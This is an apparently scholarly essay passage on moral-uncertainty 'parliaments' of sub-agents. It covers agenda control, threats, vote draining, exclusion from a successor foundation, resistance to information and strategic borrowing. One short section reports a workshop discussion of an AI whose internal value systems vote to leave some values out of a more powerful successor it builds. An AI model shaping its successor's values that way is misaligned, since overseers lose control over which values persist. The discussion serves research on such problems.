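The project that enters last always wins if the sub-agents vote sincerely and never wins if they look ahead. If Future sets the order and can tell how the others will vote, it can therefore get C in either case. It should enter C last if they vote sincerely, and put C against B in the first vote if they look ahead.

The outcome also depends on the voting format. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (Horan, 2021) describes the two formats that most research assumes. In the Anglo-American format, which James has just used, voters compare two options and carry the winner forward. In the Euro-Latin format, they vote on one option at a time and adopt the first that a majority approves. If James takes A, B and C in that order under the Euro-Latin format, sincere sub-agents reject A, since only Poverty likes it best, and then choose B over C. Sub-agents that look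 ahead know that rejecting A leads to B, so Poverty and Future approve A. The order A, B, C can produce any of the three projects, depending on the format and on whether the sub-agents look ahead.

James can't avoid this by finding a neutral agenda because, as Horan notes, no agenda of this sort with more than two options treats them all alike. When voters look ahead, the last option to enter an Anglo-American agenda wins only if it is a Condorcet winner. The same is true of each of the last two options in a Euro-Latin agenda.

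Proportional chances voting avoids the problem if all three projects are on one ballot, since each has a one-in-three chance. But if James first holds a lottery between A and B, then another between the winner and C, and the sub-agents vote sincerely, C's chance rises to 5/9. Under majority voting, the order doesn't affect the result when one sub-agent has more than half the weight, because that sub-agent wins every vote.

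### How far a setter can go

With three options, a setter can at best get its favourite of the three. A budget can be divided in far more ways. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) found that when options vary along several dimensions, a setter facing short-sighted voters can reach any outcome by making the right proposals in the right order. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result, showing that, in general, a chain of majority votes connects almost any two points in the space of options.

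Suppose James's default is to give $35,000 to Poverty's cause, $40,000 to Animals' and $25,000 to Future's, written (35, 40, 25). Each sub-agent cares only about its own cause. All three vote, but only Future makes proposals. Future first proposes (36, 0, 64), which passes because Poverty gains 1. It then proposes (0, 1, 99), which passes because Animals gains 1. A majority approved each step, but the combined amount for Poverty and Animals fell from 75 to 1.

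It seems that sub-agents with foresight would stop this at the first vote, and earlier research partly supported that view. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that when voters look ahead, a setter that must fix its whole list of proposals in advance can't reach any option that the default "covers". The default covers an option if a majority prefers the default to it and everything that beats the default also beats that option.

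Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, dropped the fixed list. Their model has a known number of rounds. In each round, the setter makes a proposal, and a majority vote decides whether it replaces the current default. The default after the last round takes effect. Everyone looks ahead, and the setter can adapt each proposal to earlier votes but can't commit in advance to later proposals.

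Their result depends on a condition they call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every option other than the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. With m options, no ties in anyone's ranking and at least m − 1 rounds, the setter gets its favourite from every initial default if and only if the problem is manipulable.

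James's budget shows why foresight doesn't help. Suppose there are two rounds, all amounts are in whole thousands, and a sub-agent votes for a proposal only if it will end up with more. In the last round, Future will offer the rival with the smaller default 1 more than that default, and take everything else. If the default is still (35, 40, 25), the final division will be (36, 0, 64). If (36, 0, 64) passed in the first round, the final division will be (0, 1, 99). The second sub-agent therefore has a reason to vote for the first proposal even if it foresees the last round, because it will end up with 1 instead of 0.

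In the first round, then, a vote against the proposal leads to (36, 0, 64) and a vote for it leads to (0, 1, 99). Animals gets nothing in the first case and 1 in the second, so it votes for a proposal that appears to take away all its money. Poverty can see what is coming but has only one vote. (The setter in Ali and colleagues' model has no vote of its own, but the reasoning is the same.)

The condition can also fail. In the cycle between A, B and C, a setter without a vote that ranks them A, B, C can start from C and get A in two rounds. A setter that ranks them A, C, B is stuck if the default is C, because only B beats C and the setter likes B even less. It might do better if it could commit to a bad last proposal. In one example by Ali and colleagues with four options, a setter gets only its second choice, but could get its first by committing to a final proposal it would rather not make.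 The voters would then accept the setter's favourite to avoid that proposal.

Problems about dividing money are manipulable, and Ali and colleagues find that three rounds are enough for the setter under majority rule. Almost all problems in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions are also manipulable, though problems with one or two usually aren't. A setter can therefore gain by bundling a narrow decision with others, even ones already settled in its favour.

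The model suggests two defences against a setter. The first is to negotiate without a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite work showing that a setter has much less power when negotiations can continue indefinitely, and they point out that a setter would benefit from inventing a deadline. The second is to give every sub-agent a veto, as in the bargaining model. James's budget would then stay at (35, 40, 25), since any other division takes money from somebody.

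Having sub-agents take turns proposing is a weaker defence against agenda control than it sounds. In a model of legislators competing for local projects, Bernheim and two other economists found that the last proposer is effectively a dictator, so James would have to keep the sub-agents from knowing who will propose last. Requiring a larger majority doesn't always help either. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, Evdokimov (2024) finds that a higher threshold can let an agenda setter extract more when voters hold private information and the setter keeps proposing until they accept something.

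Some work on spatial voting is more reassuring. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller argue that it is much easier to move a vote towards the centre of the voters' preferences than away from it, so plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre. This fits choices in which sub-agents want different amounts of the same things, but it offers little reassurance when each sub-agent wants all the money.

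### The fallback as a threat

A setter with only one proposal can still do well if the alternative is bad enough. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official who wants the largest possible budget and puts one figure to the voters. If they reject it, they get a fallback budget that the official can't change.

For James, this could be the budget for one domain, such as medical charities. One sub-agent, the setter, proposes an amount and wants as much as possible. Another decides whether to accept, and its ideal is 50 (in thousands of dollars). Suppose it considers going over its ideal as bad as falling short by the same amount. If the fallback is 20, rejection leaves it 30 below its ideal, so it will accept anything less than 30 above, and the setter can get nearly 80. If the fallback is 45, the setter can get only about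 55. When the fallback is below the ideal, the limit is twice the ideal minus the fallback.

With a fallback of zero, the setter could get almost 100, twice what the deciding sub-agent wants. With a fallback of 50 or more, the setter can't improve on the fallback, because the deciding sub-agent would reject any increase. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally, without assuming symmetry, that when the fallback is below the median voter's ideal, lowering it never reduces the approved budget and may raise it.

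This leads to a result they call "seemingly perverse", that voters may be better off if the official can raise some money without asking them. The right to refuse every dollar protects voters less than it seems to, because a refusal leaves them with nothing. James might make the same mistake if he required every cause to justify its whole budget from zero each year, because that rule gives the most power to whoever writes the proposals.

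The setter also takes more than it would in a bargain. When the fallback is 20, the deciding sub-agent is no better off with 80 than with no deal, so the setter gets all of the gain. Under Nash's bargaining solution, both would get some of it. A sub-agent does much better when it can make a counter-offer than when it can only say yes or no.

Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing the model on school budgets in Oregon. The fallback there was the amount a district could levy without a vote. It grew by 6% a year from a base that went back to 1916, so it varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to current spending. District officials had no control over it, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the fallback from the effect of what people wanted.

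### Total first or shares first

James may also have to decide how much to give away in total. He could fix the total first and then divide it among the domains, or decide the amount for each domain and add them up. Fixing the total first doesn't always restrain spending.

Three sub-agents with equal votes decide how much to give to two domains, health and animal welfare. Poverty wants 50 for health and 10 for animals, and Animals wants 10 for health and 50 for animals. Thrift wants to keep most of the money and give 10 to each. Each sub-agent judges a budget by its straight-line distance from the sub-agent's own ideal. When people vote on a single amount and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, the middle ideal beats every other amount.

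If James settles the domains separately, the sub-agents choose 10 for health, because their ideals are 50, 10 and 10. They also choose 10 for animals, so he gives away 20 in total. Their ideal totals are 60, 60 and 20, so if he fixes the total first, they choose 60, which is three times as much, and then divide it equally.

If a sub-agent that wants to give 50 to each domain replaces Thrift, separate votes produce 50 for each, or 100 in all. The ideal totals are now 60, 60 and 100, so a vote on the total still gives 60, and this time fixing the total first reduces spending. The effect depends on who holds the middle position on each question. In both cases, Poverty and Animals hold it on the total, and the third sub-agent holds it in the separate votes.

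Ehrhart, Gardner and colleagues (2006), in *Budget Processes*, compared the two orders in laboratory experiments. Their evidence supports the theory that neither order reliably produces the smaller budget. The effect occurs in these examples without an agenda setter or strategic voting, so James can't dismiss it as a trick by one sub-agent. He may have caused it himself, just by deciding on the total before or after the details.

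### Keeping questions off the list

Someone has to choose the options before a vote. Newberry and Ord let delegates propose new ones, so the Poverty or Animals delegate could add a shared project that James had overlooked.

Sub-agents may also have reasons not to raise an issue. *Deciding on what to Decide* (Barberà and Gerber, 2021) studies groups in which some members choose the issues and everyone then votes on them. Nobody can withdraw an issue once it is on the agenda. A member may hold back an issue it would win, because raising it could lead another member to raise one it would lose. For example, Animals might win a vote to fund a sanctuary, but proposing the sanctuary might lead Poverty to call for a limit on all animal spending and win that vote.

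A chair can sometimes keep an issue off the agenda just by announcing the order of votes. Small changes in preferences can also produce very different agendas. Anyone reviewing a decision should therefore ask which questions never came up, and whether a sub-agent had a reason not to raise them.

### Evidence from committees and real rankings

The best-known experiments on agendas grew out of a decision at a flying club. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) explain that their large club was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the number of possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

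The researchers concluded from their experiments with committees that someone who controls only the agenda can sometimes control the group's decision. They did not know how wide a range of circumstances this covered, or exactly why the influence worked. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), notes that the earlier evidence was clear only for committees whose members could hardly talk to one another. Members who can talk may agree on a common plan and defeat the agenda. Sub-agents that can make binding deals might do the same.

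However, people who can trade votes don't necessarily use them against the agenda setter. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a known series of proposals, one at a time. A chair controlled the order in some committees, while in others it was fixed from outside. In both cases, members formed coalitions that favoured early proposals. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, but other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

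The strongest contrary evidence comes from real rankings. In *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2017) took 136 sets of rankings from PrefLib, an online collection of preference data, and calculated which options could win if someone chose the order and everyone voted sincerely. The table gives the average share of options, excluding the original winner, that a setter could make win.

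| Number of options | Euro-Latin format | Anglo-American format |
|---|---|---|
| Three or four (108 sets) | 15.7% | 0% |
| More than four (28 sets) | 9.9% | 3.4% |

The zero means that all 108 smaller sets had a Condorcet winner, which always wins in the Anglo-American format if voters are sincere. The Euro-Latin format is more vulnerable because a Condorcet winner can lose if it is put to a vote too early. Suppose three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, A, C; and C, A, B. A beats B and C head to head. But if the committee votes on A first, only one voter prefers it to both B and C, so the committee rejects it and then adopts B.

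Bredereck and colleagues conclude that successful agenda control is very rare in practice. This is good evidence that real people's rankings of a short list seldom form a cycle. Even if three sub-agents each ranked three projects at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6%, would form a cycle.

The evidence is weaker on other kinds of agenda control. The data did not come from parliaments, and the test varied only the order, not the fallback, the list of options or proposals that respond to earlier votes. The options were also separate ones rather than divisions of a budget, where cycles are unavoidable if each sub-agent wants more for its own cause. James can probably worry less about the order when he picks one of four charities, and more about who makes the proposals when he divides $100,000.

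All these experiments and rankings involve groups of people, so none shows that sub-agents inside one decision-maker set agendas against one another. The theorems apply to any voters, real or imaginary, that meet their assumptions. Findings about conversation, favours and punishment depend on human psychology, so James can't assume that his sub-agents would return a favour unless he builds that into the model. The closest evidence for artificial sub-agents is Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday test, in which adding an option changed the decision, but the test didn't vary the order or the proposer.

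### A test James can run

James can find out how much the agenda matters by running the same decision several times and changing one feature at a time.

1. Write down the current agenda: the options, their order, the voting format, the fallback, the proposer and the number of rounds. Calculate the result and each sub-agent's utility.
2. Try every order in both formats, once with sincere sub-agents and once with sub-agents that look ahead.
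3. Move the fallback from zero to last year's amount, and then to an amount that the deciding sub-agent would choose.
4. Let each sub-agent make the proposals in turn, with one round and then with several. Let each add one option to the list or remove one.
5. If the total is open, settle it before the domain budgets and then after them.

He should record how far the result moves each time. For the examples above, the record would look like this.

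| What changes | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order of A, B and C, with sub-agents that look ahead | Three orders | B, C or A |
| Fallback for a domain, when the deciding sub-agent wants 50 | 0, 20 or 45 | About 100, 80 or 55 |
| Proposer, starting from (35, 40, 25) with two rounds | Poverty, Animals or Future | The proposer gets 99 |
| When to fix the total, with Thrift as the third sub-agent | First or last | 60 or 20 |

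The number of orders grows quickly, but sincere voting in the Anglo-American format allows a shortcut. Bredereck and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that an option can win under some order only if it belongs to the smallest group of options that all beat every option outside the group. If that group has one member, James can stop testing the order. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes a one-round procedure for finding a Condorcet winner when everyone's ideal option is public knowledge, and finding one would also let him stop. Neither method can settle a cycle, because a cycle has no Condorcet winner.

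To see who gains, James can compare each sub-agent's utility under the current agenda with its average utility under the alternative agendas. If Future does much better than its average, he should check who chose the order, the fallback and the list. Such a gain shows that the result depends on the agenda as well as on the sub-agents' weights and preferences. It doesn't prove manipulation, since James may have picked the agenda out of habit.

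If the result hardly changes, he can keep the agenda that is easiest to use. If it changes a lot, he should choose a rule for the sensitive feature before he knows which sub-agent the rule will favour. He could put all the options on one ballot, draw the order by lot, or use last year's division as the fallback. That fallback favours whoever did well last year, so he should test it too.

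## Finding where one sub-agent gains by weakening another

A sub-agent that can't get its way with its present share of power may do better by weakening a rival. Strategic undermining means spending effort to reduce a rival's power or results rather than to advance one's own aims directly. Harm to a rival doesn't prove strategic undermining. For example, Anti-natalist's contraception programme in Procreation cancels out the fertility programme, but Anti-natalist would fund contraception even if it had no rival.

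To test whether a sub-agent gains from an action by undermining a rival, James can recalculate the action's value to that sub-agent, assuming the action can't change the rival's power, votes or concessions. If the sub-agent no longer gains, its original gain came only from weakening the rival.

### Threats

Suppose Animals and Poverty have equal weights. If they agree on a plan, a second donor adds to James's money and they have $100,000 to divide. If they don't agree, each has $20,000 to spend. A deal adds $60,000 to the total, and the Nash bargaining solution splits that gain equally. Each gets $30,000 on top of its $20,000, for a total of $50,000.

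Now suppose Animals can commit to a threat. If the talks fail, it will spend 10 of its 20 on a campaign that undoes 40 worth of poverty work. The disagreement point changes from (20, 20) to (10, −20), with Animals listed first. A deal now raises the total by 110, from −10 to 100. Each sub-agent gets 55 more than its fallback, so Animals gets 65 and Poverty gets 35. The campaign never happens, but Animals gains 15 from being able to commit to it.

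*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes Nash's 1953 model of such threats as having two stages. Each bargainer first declares what it will do if talks fail, and these declarations fix the disagreement point. They then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gain over that point. Because each bargainer knows how the second stage will go, it picks the threat that most improves its final share.

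Kohlberg and Neyman also give a shortcut, which they credit to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, for bargainers who can transfer payoffs to each other. Let s be the largest total available, and let d be the value of a contest in which the first bargainer tries to maximize its lead over the second, and the second tries to minimize it. The first bargainer gets (s + d)/2 and the second gets (s − d)/2. In James's case, s is 100 and d is 10 − (−20) = 30, which again gives 65 and 35. A sub-agent gains from a threat that would hurt its rival more than itself, and the gain is half the difference, here (40 − 10)/2 = 15.

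Threat power can be hard to see. In one of Kohlberg and Neyman's examples, one player chooses a row, the other chooses a column, and the table gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

By choosing the top row, the row player finishes one point ahead whatever the column player does. So d is 1, and the solution divides the best total of 3 into 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player. An even split of 1.5 each would seem natural if we looked only at what each player can guarantee itself, which is 0 for both. James should therefore compare how far each sub-agent could get ahead of the other, as well as what each could get alone.

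If Poverty can make the same threat as Animals, the threats cancel out and the split returns to 50 each. But if bargaining fails, each would now end up with −30 instead of 20.

Vetoes protected sub-agents against an agenda setter, but they also make threats easier. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to larger groups and consider four players who each get 1 if a project goes ahead. If one of them can block it without an extra penalty, that player's position is worth 1.5 and each of the others' is worth 5/6. A penalty for blocking reduces this advantage, and a penalty of 2 or more removes it. In a very large group, the power to block is worth about 25% of everything the group produces. If two players must both approve the project, their positions are worth 42% together, but if either one's approval is enough, they are worth only 8.5% together. If a single blocker faces a penalty equal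 to half of the output it destroys, the 25% falls to about 6%.

These figures assume that players carry out their threats. If James's talks fail, the campaign will cost Animals 10 and bring it nothing, so Poverty might reasonably refuse to pay and expect Animals to back down. Osborne and Pitchik make a related criticism in *Profit-sharing in a collusive industry*. They argue that although Nash's variable-threat solution picks out a single outcome, no well-formulated account of the bargainers' separate choices supports it. Threats become more believable when the same sub-agents meet repeatedly, because carrying one out now can win concessions later.

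### Can James rule out blackmail?

If James is only imagining his sub-agents, he can forbid blackmail, as Bostrom wanted to, but he has to define it. A ban on harming rivals would be too broad, because it would stop Anti-natalist from ever funding contraception. A ban on refusing to cooperate would be broader still, since every bargainer must be free to walk away.

A better rule applies the test above, so that the disagreement point includes only what each sub-agent would do if it couldn't influence the other's concessions. Animals would then spend its 20 on animals, the disagreement point would stay at (20, 20), and each side would get 50. This removes the contest that produces threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes that contest as each side trying to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

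The rule depends on knowing what a sub-agent would have done anyway. "Pay me or I'll run the campaign" is blackmail if Animals invented the campaign to get paid, but an ordinary trade if Animals had its own reasons to run it. James can tell the difference because he wrote the sub-agents' utilities. An engineer who trained them would have to infer their motives from their behaviour, and a sub-agent that profits from threats has a reason to make them look like projects it would pursue anyway.

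A commenter on *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* saw threats as one example of a wider problem, that intelligent delegates will find moves nobody planned for. The commenter suggested replacing the delegates' intelligence with a fixed algorithm that decides which deals they accept. That would prevent blackmail if the algorithm ignored threats, but the delegates could no longer invent a compromise that James had missed, which is much of the reason for having them.

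### Draining a rival's votes

Under Nash voting, one sub-agent can weaken another by making it use up its vote budget. Ecoffet and Lehman raised this possibility but didn't test it. Their experiment with two trolley problems can't settle the question, because the number of people in danger in the second problem was random.

An invented game shows when a sub-agent would gain by draining another's vote. Poverty and Animals have equal weights and one vote each, and they are about to decide which of them gets a grant worth 10 points to the winner. Each votes for itself and a coin toss breaks the tie, so each expects 5 points. But suppose Animals can first force a vote on closing a clinic, which would give Animals 10 points and take 50 from Poverty. A tie keeps the clinic open, and a sub-agent that votes on the clinic can't vote on the grant. The table lists Poverty's expected points first.

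| | Animals votes to close the clinic | Animals saves its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty defends the clinic | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| Poverty saves its vote | −40, 10 | 5, 5 |

In every cell, one sub-agent would do better by switching, so in the only Nash equilibrium both choose at random. Poverty defends the clinic half the time, and Animals attacks it one time in ten. Animals expects 7.5 and Poverty expects 0.5. The clinic closes only 5% of the time, but that risk is enough to make Poverty often waste its vote on defense. If both sub-agents received a new vote for the grant, Poverty would always defend the clinic and Animals would expect 5 again, so Animals' entire gain comes from making Poverty use up its vote.

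Draining a rival works best when the attacker has a real interest in the issue, or when the rival can't tell whether it does. High stakes for the rival aren't enough. If Animals gained nothing from closing the clinic, it would never benefit from using its only vote there, and a Poverty sub-agent that knew this would ignore the proposal.

James could check a record of his decisions for a sub-agent that keeps raising issues on which a rival has far more at stake, then wins later votes once that rival has spent its budget. He could prevent this by giving each decision its own budget, but the sub-agents could then no longer save votes for the decisions they care about most, which was the main advantage of a shared budget. Variance voting has no budgets to drain, but a rule-based sub-agent that could add options would have a reason to add the doomsday option, because it weakens the utilitarian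 vote. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest encouraging cooperation with methods from research on groups of learning agents, but this too is untested.

### Leaving a rival out of the successor

James might set up a foundation to make all his future grants. Suppose his weights are now 40% for Poverty, 35% for Animals and 25% for Future, and that a majority of the weight decides the foundation's charter. Any two sub-agents can then write a charter that excludes the third. If the members divide the money in proportion to their old weights, Animals and Future can raise their shares to 58% and 42% by excluding Poverty. They leave Poverty out because it has the most weight, so either of them would get a smaller share with it as a partner.

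A comment on *Polymath-style attack* describes the same problem for an AI system. Participants at two Boston MIRIx workshops, supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed an AI whose values come from several value systems that vote. The AI is building a more powerful successor and could give it only some of those values. The value systems that would be included vote for this, and those that would be left out vote against it. The participants called this the problem of ensemble stability. None of the voting systems they tried reliably prevented such exclusions. The alternative was a special rule for building successors, but they thought it would be hard to define without loopholes.

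Sub-agents that look further ahead can be protected from exclusion. Suppose a majority in the foundation can later replace the foundation with another one. If Future helps Animals exclude Poverty, Animals will have 58% of the weight and can exclude Future next. If Future joins Poverty instead, Poverty will have 62% and can do the same. Future should refuse both offers, and Animals should refuse to join Poverty for the same reason, so all three stay. A charter that fixes the members' shares permanently would remove this protection, because Future could then join Animals and be sure of keeping its 42%. Binding agreements helped sub-agents compromise in earlier examples, but here they help two sub-agents exclude the third.

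One reply to the comment compares exclusion to forming a permanent majority voting bloc. It suggests that delegates that expect a lottery to decide votes should agree, before they know which proposals will come up and in what order, never to support excluding anyone. But a delegate that expects little from ordinary negotiation may refuse to agree if it thinks it will get a chance to exclude the others first.

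James could require every sub-agent's consent to a new charter, but that would give each of them a veto, which they could use to make the kinds of threats described above. He would also have to decide what else counts as building a successor. A ten-year contract, or an adviser hired because they share Animals' views, could exclude Poverty from many decisions even without a new charter.

Sub-agents also differ in how much they care about later control. A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, a post that treats a person's preferences as competing for power, imagines someone who got drunk at a party and feels terrible the next morning. The motive to be productive then has a reason to commit the person to not drinking again, and the motive to have fun doesn't resist because it cares little about the future. Yet many people go on drinking for years, even though this account suggests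 that long-term motives should eventually win. The commenter guesses that the short-term motive is hard to suppress completely, because advertising and friends keep reviving it, and that it isn't entirely short-term, because partying can become part of someone's identity and give that person a lasting reason to defend it.

### Resisting information

Evidence that changes James's credences also changes his sub-agents' weights, so a sub-agent may oppose a study that would help James. Whether it opposes the study depends on whose predictions it uses.

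Suppose James has 60% credence in Poverty's theory and 40% in Animals', and divides his budget in the same proportions. He can spend a month studying arguments about the moral status of animals. He thinks the arguments have an 80% chance of favouring Animals' theory if it is true, and a 30% chance of favouring it if Poverty's theory is true. Overall, the chance of a result that favours Animals is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. By Bayes' rule, his credence in Animals' theory will rise to 64% after a favourable result and fall to 16% after an unfavourable one.

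If both sub-agents share James's predictions, Animals expects a share of 0.5 × 64% + 0.5 × 16% = 40%, the same as it has now, and Poverty expects to stay at 60%. The same is true of any study, because anyone who updates correctly expects their credence to stay the same on average. A sub-agent whose utility rises in proportion to its money would therefore pay nothing for the study.

With diminishing returns, both sub-agents would give up some of their share to prevent the study. If utility is the square root of a sub-agent's share, Animals has an expected utility of 0.5 × √0.64 + 0.5 × √0.16 = 0.6 with the study, compared with about 0.63 from a certain 40%. Animals would accept a guaranteed 36% to avoid the risk, and Poverty would accept about 57.5% instead of its 60%. James's parliament could therefore unanimously oppose a study that would help show which of its members is right.

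The conclusion reverses if each sub-agent predicts as though its own theory were true. Animals then gives a favourable result an 80% chance and expects a share of 0.8 × 64 + 0.2 × 16 = 54.4%. Poverty gives it a 30% chance and expects its own share to rise to 69.6%, so both support the study. Such a sub-agent never expects its share to fall when James interprets the evidence correctly, so if it objects, it probably expects him to misread the result.

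This is a possible remedy for imagined delegates, since James can choose how they make predictions. But the expected shares add up to 124%, so at least one sub-agent is too optimistic, as in the bet on the colour of the cake. The sub-agents would also pay for the study because they expect to gain power, and the price they would accept might not match the study's value to James. Sub-agents that learn from experience would probably come to expect what usually happens, which is closer to the first case.

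The sub-agents could instead insure each other against changes in weight. If Animals and Poverty agree to keep a 40–60 split whatever James learns, neither has a reason to oppose the study, but the study can no longer affect the budget. A partial version would protect only this year's shares and let new credences determine next year's, but James would then spend part of his money according to beliefs he no longer holds. He could also set aside a fixed research budget outside the sub-agents' control, although he would have to choose its size without their help.

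### Exaggerating urgency to borrow

A loan between sub-agents can benefit both. If Future can do much more good with money this year and Animals can wait, Animals can lend part of its share and get back more later. But Future has an incentive to exaggerate the urgency if that gets it a larger loan or easier terms.

Whether a sub-agent gains by exaggerating depends on the terms of the loan. Suppose Future borrows 10 from Animals and must repay 12 next year. If money spent this year does only 10% more good than money spent next year, Future loses from the loan, because 10 spent now is worth 11 spent later. Exaggerating would only hurt it. But if Future has to repay only once its own forecasts show that the danger has become less urgent, it can avoid ever repaying by reporting greater danger every year. If it borrows 10 at the start of each year at 20% interest, it will owe about 89 after five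 years. If it gets 25 a year, that is more than three and a half years' income, so Animals probably won't get all its money back.

Future can have the same effect on Animals without lying, because a theory with badly mistaken beliefs about the world may sincerely predict a crisis every year. Separate budgets were supposed to protect Animals from this kind of mistake, and open-ended lending removes that protection.

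If Future's estimate of the danger rises year after year, that is weaker evidence of exaggeration than it seems, because an honest forecaster can raise an estimate slightly in most years and occasionally cut it sharply, with the changes averaging out to zero. James would do better to have Future state in advance which events would raise or lower its estimate, then compare these predictions with what happens.

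He could also require a fixed repayment date and let Animals take the money directly from Future's next budget. But a strict rule would make Future repay even if it faced a real emergency on that date. Concrete predictions also take work, especially predictions about dangers that have never occurred, so a sub-agent with a good case may be unable to make one in time to get the loan.

### Binding the next holder of power

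Sub-agents may also take turns. If James follows whichever theory he finds most convincing each year, the sub-agent in charge this year may not be in charge next year. It can still influence next year's decisions by spending the money in advance.

Economists have studied this problem in governments. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models governments that disagree about how to divide spending between two public goods. Each uses debt to influence its successors' choices, and together they borrow more than a single planner would. They borrow more when they disagree more strongly and when the government in office is less likely to be re-elected.

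A simplified version for James has two years, with 100 to spend in each. Poverty controls the first year and can borrow an amount b from the second year without interest. It stays in control with probability q. Otherwise Animals takes over and gives nothing to poverty. If Poverty's utility in each year is the square root of what its cause receives, it chooses b to maximise

√(100 + b) + q√(100 − b)

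The solution is b = 100(1 − q²)/(1 + q²), where b is the amount Poverty borrows and q is its chance of staying in control. Poverty borrows nothing if it is certain to stay, 22 if its chance is 80%, 60 if it is 50%, and 92 if it is 20%. It borrows less when the two sub-agents disagree less. If Animals would spend a quarter of its money on poverty, Poverty borrows 28 instead of 60 at a 50% chance of staying.

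A sub-agent can also use debt to limit its successor's spending when the two disagree about how much to spend. Persson and Svensson (1989), in *Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit*, consider a conservative government that wants low public spending and knows that its successor will want more. Debt leaves the successor with less to spend, and spending ends up between the levels each government would choose if it held power throughout. If the conservative government is more stubborn than its successor, in a sense the model defines, it borrows more than it would if it expected to stay in power. In James's case, Thrift, the sub-agent that wants to keep most of the money, could run up debts to stop a more generous successor from giving it away.

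Under both models, James can check whether the sub-agent in charge is trying to bind its successor by comparing what it borrows with what it would borrow if it were certain to stay in control. The difference measures how much of the borrowing is an attempt to bind the successor. Multi-year pledges count as borrowing too, since they use up money that a later sub-agent would otherwise direct. A large debt alone doesn't prove such an attempt, because a sub-agent that expected to stay might also borrow for a project that can't wait.

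The sub-agents might agree beforehand to ban borrowing, but one that gains control may want to break the agreement. Suppose each has a 50% chance of controlling each year. Each expects a total utility of 10 with balanced budgets, but only about 9.5 if whoever controls the first year borrows 60. Once Poverty is in charge, however, it expects 15.8 with the debt and 15 without it, so it wants to borrow. *Voting on the Budget Deficit* (1990) finds the same conflict among voters. They all agree in advance that a balanced budget is best, but under majority rule they don't keep to it if present and future majorities disagree.

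The ban therefore must be hard for the sub-agent in charge to repeal, and it will also block some borrowing that both would want. When the money can be divided, James can avoid this by giving each sub-agent its share every year and letting it borrow only from its own future shares. Poverty would then have no reason to spend next year's money early just to keep it from Animals, as long as it expects its share to stay the same.

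## Checking whether related decisions fit together

Even if James gives every sub-agent its proper weight in each decision, keeps the agenda neutral and prevents undermining, he can still end up with a set of decisions that all his sub-agents dislike. To find such cases, he has to compare his decisions with one another.

### Two choices settled separately

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman called Jenny who faces two independent choices. She can kill one person or let two others die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense theory. Under total utilitarianism, killing the one person is slightly better than letting two die, and funding the extinction work is much better than helping the homeless. Under the common-sense theory, killing is much worse and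 helping the homeless is slightly better. The table lists utilities for the Utilitarian sub-agent first and the Common Sense sub-agent second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The choice about killing is worth 19 points to Common Sense and 1 to Utilitarian, and these figures are reversed for the choice about money.

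Suppose Jenny's sub-agents bargain over each choice separately, and failing to agree would leave each with its worst outcome. Nash's formula doesn't depend on the units of each sub-agent's utility, so in a choice between two options it gives the same result whether a sub-agent has 1 point at stake or 19. With equal credences, that result is a fair coin toss for each choice. All four combinations of outcomes are then equally likely, and each sub-agent's expected utility is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0. One time in four, Jenny kills someone and gives the money to homeless people, although both sub-agents would much prefer that she do the opposite in both choices.

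If Jenny treats the two choices as one choice among four options, the formula selects (9, 9). Each sub-agent's lowest utility among the Pareto-optimal options is −10, so each gains 19 and the product is 361, compared with 20 × 0 = 0 for (10, −10). In effect, each sub-agent concedes the choice where it has 1 point at stake in exchange for the one where it has 19. Tossing one coin for both choices wouldn't give the same benefit, because the winner would get its way on both and each sub-agent would again expect 0.

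Jenny reaches (9, 9) by maximizing a weighted sum, even if she takes the choices one at a time. With equal weights and a common scale, she lets two die rather than kill because 19 is more than 1, and she chooses the extinction work for the same reason. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this works only if the choices are separable under every theory, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the stakes in the other.

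However, the weighted sum loses this advantage if Jenny rescales the theories' utilities separately for each choice. Rescaling gives 1 point and 19 points the same spread, which produces a tie. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out this problem with rescaling. Variance voting reduces it, since its averages bring some information about other decisions into each one.

### How much to decide at once

A small-world model treats the choices one at a time, while a grand-world model treats them as a single joint choice. The grandest possible model has only one decision, the choice of a plan for the rest of Jenny's life that covers everything that might happen. Nobody could use it, because even 20 yes-or-no decisions can be combined in more than a million ways, before allowing for any surprises.

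Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must therefore give much the same answer under many small-world descriptions. They call this small-world consistency, and the Nash approach lacks it.

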